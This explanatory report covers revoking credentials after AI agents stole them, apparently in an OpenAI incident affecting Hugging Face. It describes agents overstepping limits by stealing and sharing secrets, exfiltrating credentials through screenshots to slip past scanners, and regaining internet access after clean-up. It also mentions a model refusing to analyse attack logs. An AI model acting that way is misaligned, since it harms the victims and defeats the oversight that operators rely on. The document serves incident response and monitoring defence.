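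The software that runs an agent could inspect each tool's output for secrets before the model reads it. If it found one, it could record the run, time and source, replace the secret with a label, and alert a responder. The responder would have the stolen credential on the list within seconds and could contact the issuer before the agent used it.

That would be faster than OpenAI's new monitors, which examine models' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. OpenAI says the monitors would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach. But half an hour can be too long for a single stolen credential, since the agents shared Hugging Face's first production credentials in less time than that.

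A scanner detects tokens that always start with the same characters more reliably than it detects passwords. Searching for long random strings finds more secrets but also flags harmless strings, such as the hashes that identify versions of code. A plain scan can also miss encoded secrets, and many of the secrets at Hugging Face were encoded.

An agent can also receive a secret in a form that a text scanner doesn't read. In July, one OpenAI run used a website screenshot service to render a page containing data from a Hugging Face server, then recovered cloud storage credentials from the image. A scanner also misses secrets that never pass through the operator's tools. The agents' script on Hugging Face's workers uploaded temporary machine credentials straight to a dataset, so OpenAI could have scanned them only if one of its agents later opened the file.

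False alarms could overwhelm the responders. Suppose agents produce a million tool outputs a day, of which 100 contain a real secret. A scanner that catches 90% of the secrets and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other outputs would raise about 1,090 alerts, of which only 90, about one in twelve, would be real. Automatically revoking everything the scanner flagged would cause many needless outages. Replacing a suspected secret with a label does less harm, although it can break a task that legitimately needs the hidden text.

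Controlling which credentials an agent can use may be easier than finding every one it reads. An operator could send all of an agent's requests through a proxy that refuses any credential the broker did not issue. An agent that found a token in a public dataset could then read it but not use it from its own sandbox. The proxy would have to decrypt the agent's traffic and recognise credentials in many formats, so it would make some of the same errors as a scanner. It would also not work once the agent could run code elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in the Modal sandbox.

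### Planted credentials

Defenders don't have to work out whether a decoy credential is a secret, because they already know what it looks like. The decoy key at CircleCI gave an early sign of a human intruder. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested whether decoys work against AI agents and whether an alert can cut off their access automatically.

In the main experiment, an agent built on a small model tried to copy protected records from a test service. It succeeded in all 20 sessions when a real key was exposed on one page, and failed in all 20 when Ghifiardi removed the key. When Ghifiardi replaced the key with a decoy, the agent again failed every time, and the decoy also identified the agent and triggered revocation in 19 of the 20 sessions.

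The decoy's position mattered. In an earlier trial, an agent found a real key and ignored all the decoys placed elsewhere. Operators should put decoys where an agent would look first, such as the settings file of a program it controls, and remove the real secrets from there.

Revocation was fast once an alert existed. In a separate test with a decoy login page, the service refused the attacker's valid token within 303 milliseconds of the login starting. Waiting for an agent to act on the decoy took longer. In one trial with several agents, the system revoked the access of three of them 39, 54 and 59 seconds after showing them the decoy, and refused their next 58 requests. These few measurements come from small models in a simple test system, so an agent as capable as OpenAI's might recognise the decoys.

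Decoys can also catch the wrong agent. In another trial, a legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions, but it looked at the page with the decoy, used that key instead and lost its access. An agent may try an unknown key just because it looks useful, which a person doing ordinary work would have little reason to do. Ghifiardi recommends a limited and reversible response, such as the 15-minute block used in the tests. A responder can use that time to find out which run took the decoy and whether it also took any real credentials.

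## Testing that the access is gone, and rehearsing before it is needed

Before closing an incident, a team has to test whether the access still works, because a console that lists a credential as revoked shows only that somebody ordered the revocation. Google tells console users that a deleted key no longer works, but the key can keep working for up to 23 minutes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the sender recorded every revocation as delivered while half the gateways kept accepting requests.

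### The closing test

A team can close the incident once it has confirmed five things:

1. Every service that accepts a listed credential refuses it, including when the request comes from outside the organisation's network.
2. A fresh search for each foothold, and for anything that could recreate it, finds nothing.
3. The logs of the issuers and of the services that accept the credentials show no successful use since the revocation, apart from the team's own tests.
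4. The watch on those logs has outlasted the longest-lived token the agent could still hold.
5. The route by which the agent got in no longer works.

OpenAI's first clean-up shows why the last check is needed. Agents soon got back onto the internet by a route that required none of the revoked credentials. The three refused requests on 6 July gave little evidence about the rebuilt server's other routes.

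A request refused from outside the network may have been blocked by a network rule, and the credential may still work for an agent inside. The tester should therefore repeat the attempt from a clean machine inside the network.

The watch should last until the longest-lived derived token has expired and any late logs have arrived. If the team revokes the last credential at 15:00 on Tuesday, that token has 36 hours left and logs arrive up to an hour late, the watch runs until 04:00 on Thursday. Waiting can be impractical when tokens last much longer. OpenAI's rebuilt server issued tokens valid for a year, and a watch that outlasted them would have ended in July 2027. The team should invalidate such tokens, for example by retiring the key that signed them, and then test them again.

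Watching for a few days won't catch a credential that the team left off its list and nobody has used yet. At Cloudflare, four such credentials sat unused for 27 days. An alert on each revoked credential is therefore worth keeping for several months. An attempt to use one can do no harm, but it shows that somebody still has a copy and may have others.

### Trying a credential safely

A team should test only credentials that it issued or that belong to its own accounts, and ask the issuer to test the rest. The tester should use a machine the agent never reached, keep the secret out of the machine's command history, and record the time and source address of each attempt so that investigators don't mistake it for one of the agent's.

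| Credential | Harmless test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Password | One login attempt | Repeated attempts may lock out the legitimate user |
| API key or access token | Read one unimportant record that it used to open | One service may refuse it while another still accepts it |
| Refresh token | Request a new access token | If the request succeeds, there is another token to revoke |
| Temporary cloud credential | Read one unimportant file | AWS still tells a caller who it is after an administrator has denied it every permission, so that request is a poor test |
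| Signing key | Sign a token for a test user with no permissions, and present it to each service | A service that saved the old public key may accept the token |
| VPN key | Try to enrol a test machine | If it works, there is another device to remove |

Each test also needs a control, which is the same request with a working credential. If both fail, the service may simply be down.

A few refused requests are weak evidence that the access is gone while a revocation is still spreading, as Aikido's trials with deleted Google keys showed. The tester should wait until the longest known delay has passed and then send requests from several regions.

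### Measures worth keeping

Four numbers describe most of how a revocation went:

- **Median time to revoke:** how long the team took to confirm that half the credentials were dead.
- **95th-percentile time to revoke:** how long it took to confirm that 95% were dead.
- **Share confirmed dead:** the proportion of listed credentials that have passed the closing test.
- **Share found only later:** the proportion of all known credentials that the team discovered after it thought its list was complete.

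Both times should be measured from when the team opens the incident. If they were measured from when the team found each credential, a credential found a week late and revoked in five minutes would look like a success. Credentials that still work have to be included in the calculation and counted as the slowest.

In an invented incident, a team lists 200 credentials. The last column multiplies the number in each row by the time they took.

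| Credentials | Number | Time until confirmed dead | Combined hours of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| API keys that a script can delete | 150 | 10 minutes | 25 |
| Tokens whose owners the team has to find | 36 | 4 hours | 144 |
| Passwords built into running services | 9 | 30 hours | 270 |
| One signing key and four cloud administrator keys | 5 | 72 hours | 360 |

The median is ten minutes, and after two days the team can truthfully report that 97.5% of the credentials no longer work. The 95th percentile, 30 hours, is a better warning, but it still leaves out the five most powerful credentials, which make up 2.5% of the list and 45% of the combined hours. This pattern is likely in practice, because many services depend on a powerful credential and teams hesitate to break those services.

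Suppose the team finds eight more credentials a week after opening the incident and revokes them immediately. Then 3.8% of the credentials (8 ÷ 208) were found late, and the median is still ten minutes. But those eight worked for a combined 1,344 hours, compared with 799 hours for the other 200. A progress report should therefore name every credential that still works and what it gives access to.

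Published accounts rarely contain enough detail to calculate these numbers. The last one, the share found only later, can be calculated for incidents instead of credentials. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents, so that share was 25%.

### A rehearsal with planted credentials

After a real incident, nobody knows how many credentials the team missed. In a rehearsal the organiser knows, having planted them.

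The rehearsal's organiser, who takes no part in the response, creates at least one credential of each type the company uses. Each gives access only to a test system and expires within days. The organiser uses some of them to obtain others, such as a cloud session or a second administrator account, and leaves a container that restarts after deletion. A mock transcript shows some credentials in plain text and others in encoded form, but omits the rest, so responders have to find those in the issuers' logs.

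The exercise starts with an unannounced alert, perhaps at 02:00 on a Saturday. From then on, a script tries each planted credential every few seconds and records its last success, which shows when it stopped working. Afterwards the organiser removes anything the responders missed.

A perfect score in a small rehearsal is weak evidence that a team would find every credential in a real incident. A team that misses 14% of credentials on average would find all 20 planted ones about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Repeating the exercise with new hiding places gives a better estimate of the team's miss rate.

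At that hour the company needs to reach people who can stop agent runs, deny access across its whole cloud organisation, manage users in the login system, administer the code host, change network rules and accept an outage on the company's behalf. At least two people should hold each of these rights. They need emergency accounts that don't depend on the normal login system, and a contact list stored outside the staff messaging system, which the agent may be reading.

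Rehearsals are a cheap way to discover problems like these:

| Problem | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows who owns a key | Record an owner and a deputy for every key, and let responders disable keys that have neither |
| A service breaks when the team revokes its credential | Practise replacing that credential during working hours |
| The platform suspends the responder's account, as GitHub did to Florescu for four days | Keep a second administrator account and find out how to reach the platform's security staff |
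| A containment tool changes nothing because it is in trial mode | Run it for real against a planted account |
| An issuer limits how many revocations it accepts per hour | Learn the limit and arrange a higher one for emergencies |
| An AI model refuses to analyse attack logs, as happened at Hugging Face | Test the model on realistic logs and have another ready |

Discussion exercises are easier to arrange. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that few organisations are prepared for AI failures. In-Q-Tel offers 60-minute role-play sessions, including one about a biased deepfake detector. Such a session can show that nobody knows who may order a shutdown, but not that a revoked token still works.

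### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3, 2025), the US government's general guide to incident response, supports several parts of the closing test. NIST recommends that responders look for signs of persistence on other likely targets as well as on the systems they know an intruder reached, and warns that a superficial search may let an incident continue indefinitely. It also recommends checking a restored system for signs of compromise and fixing the cause of the incident before returning the system to use.

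NIST also wants organisations to set their own criteria for declaring that recovery is over. It gives high priority to exercises, including with suppliers, and says everyone with a role in the response should have the authority that role requires. It recommends documented procedures for urgent work such as redeploying the main login system. It also recommends using performance measures but doesn't specify any, and none of its recommendations sets a time limit for revoking a credential.

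Revision 3 of 800-61 does not assume that defenders use AI, according to NIST's slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. In other workshop slides, NIST proposes to update its advice on attacks against AI systems and to write new recommendations for AI misuse and malfunction. The new recommendations would probably cover an agent that steals credentials.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave more specific advice on agents. They advise organisations to test their procedures for containing a compromised agent, to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and to withdraw extra rights as soon as a sub-task is finished. They also advise keeping a register of trusted agents and keys, and denying access to any not on it. This would stop an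 agent from using an identity it had created for itself, provided the agent couldn't edit the register. The agencies set no deadline for revocation after an incident.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which is guidance for incidents like OpenAI's. It uses "super intelligence" where most writers would use "artificial intelligence". Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Revoking credentials would fit most naturally under the sixth practice, which is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. The seventh, to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, has a similar purpose to the closing test.

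The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker directed. This covers the attack on Hugging Face but not a break-in by a criminal using an agent. The document includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed. A victim can still use NIST's general guide, which applies whoever the intruder is.

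CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, covers criminal use of AI agents. CISA had responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used agents to automate parts of their work. It found that these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the attackers' basic methods, and it urges organisations to reduce their exposure to the internet, install security updates promptly and limit permissions. Eddy (2026) reported on the advice a few days later in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

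### What laboratories have promised

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) makes the most precise promise since July. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

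Together the two limits allow an hour, plus the time the monitors take to surface the activity. Detection may be quick, because the first detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it generates. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra models, it covers all work with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored.

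The new default may matter more than the time limit. Under the new rule, the on-call staff would have had to prove that the alarm was false before letting the 27 June run continue. If the rule had applied to the 19 July alert, it would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the time OpenAI gives for the theft of the 956 secrets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds a long-term goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. In its technical report, OpenAI describes tools it is developing to halt every run of a given type across the company and to end an evaluation if the people paged don't respond.

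All these targets concern stopping agents, and none of the three OpenAI documents sets one for revoking access that an agent has acquired. In the technical report, OpenAI promises clearer authority over containment measures, which could include revocation, and over notifying affected parties, but it sets no deadline for either. OpenAI could therefore pause a run on time while a token the agent stole kept working for weeks.

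Anthropic says its changes are more thorough monitoring, hardened environments, and requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch the kinds of behaviour seen in its incidents. If a monitor blocks the theft of a credential, there is nothing to revoke, but it can't help with a credential the model already has.

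A laboratory could reasonably promise that, within an hour of pausing a run, it will revoke every credential it issued itself. It could also promise to search the transcripts within a day for credentials issued by others, and to report each one to its issuer as soon as it is found. It can't promise that another company will revoke a token within an hour.

### Automatic revocation or human approval

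Automatic revocation shortens the exposure, but a false alarm can cut off legitimate users. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a machine-written summary on a site that tracks outages, reports that in June OpenAI wrongly suspended some users for 2.8 hours. The error blocked their access to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex and affected their subscriptions and credits. IsDown doesn't say whether a person or an automatic system made the mistake.

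A rough calculation can help with the choice. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, h the expected harm per hour of exposure, t the hours that human approval would take, and c the cost of a mistaken revocation. Automatic revocation is then worthwhile if

p × h × t > (1 − p) × c

Suppose one alert in twelve is real and exposure costs $100,000 an hour. If approval takes half an hour, waiting for it costs about $4,200 per alert on average. If mistakenly revoking a credential would cost $2,000, automatic revocation costs about $1,800 per alert on average, so it is the better choice. For a payment system's credential, where a mistake would cost $50,000, automatic revocation costs about $45,800 per alert on average, so it is better to ask a person.

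The answer for the payment system changes if approval takes more than five and a half hours, which could easily happen on a Saturday night. So a company may need a different rule for nights and weekends, or enough staff on call to keep approval fast.

The harm from a mistaken revocation also depends on whose credential it is. Revoking what the operator granted to a single run does little harm, because the operator is stopping that run anyway, so it should be automatic. Revoking a service account that many programs share is more difficult, and revoking a signing key can log out every user.

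A reversible automatic step, such as the 15-minute block in Ghifiardi's tests, limits the harm from mistakes. If nobody investigates in that time, the block should stay in place. OpenAI's plan to end evaluations when paged staff don't respond follows the same principle.

Official guidance allows this combination. NIST suggests that organisations consider automating some containment and removal, and authorising their cloud providers to act automatically, but it also wants responders to be able to choose actions manually. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and requiring a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. Under that recommendation, an AI agent used as a responder would need approval before revoking a signing key.

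An intruder may also turn automatic revocation against the company. An agent that learned which actions trigger revocation could set off alarms under other users' names and shut down their services, or lock out the responders. The automatic system should limit how many accounts it can disable in an hour without approval, and never disable the emergency accounts. People then need to monitor those accounts closely, because an agent that obtained one could keep it until somebody noticed.
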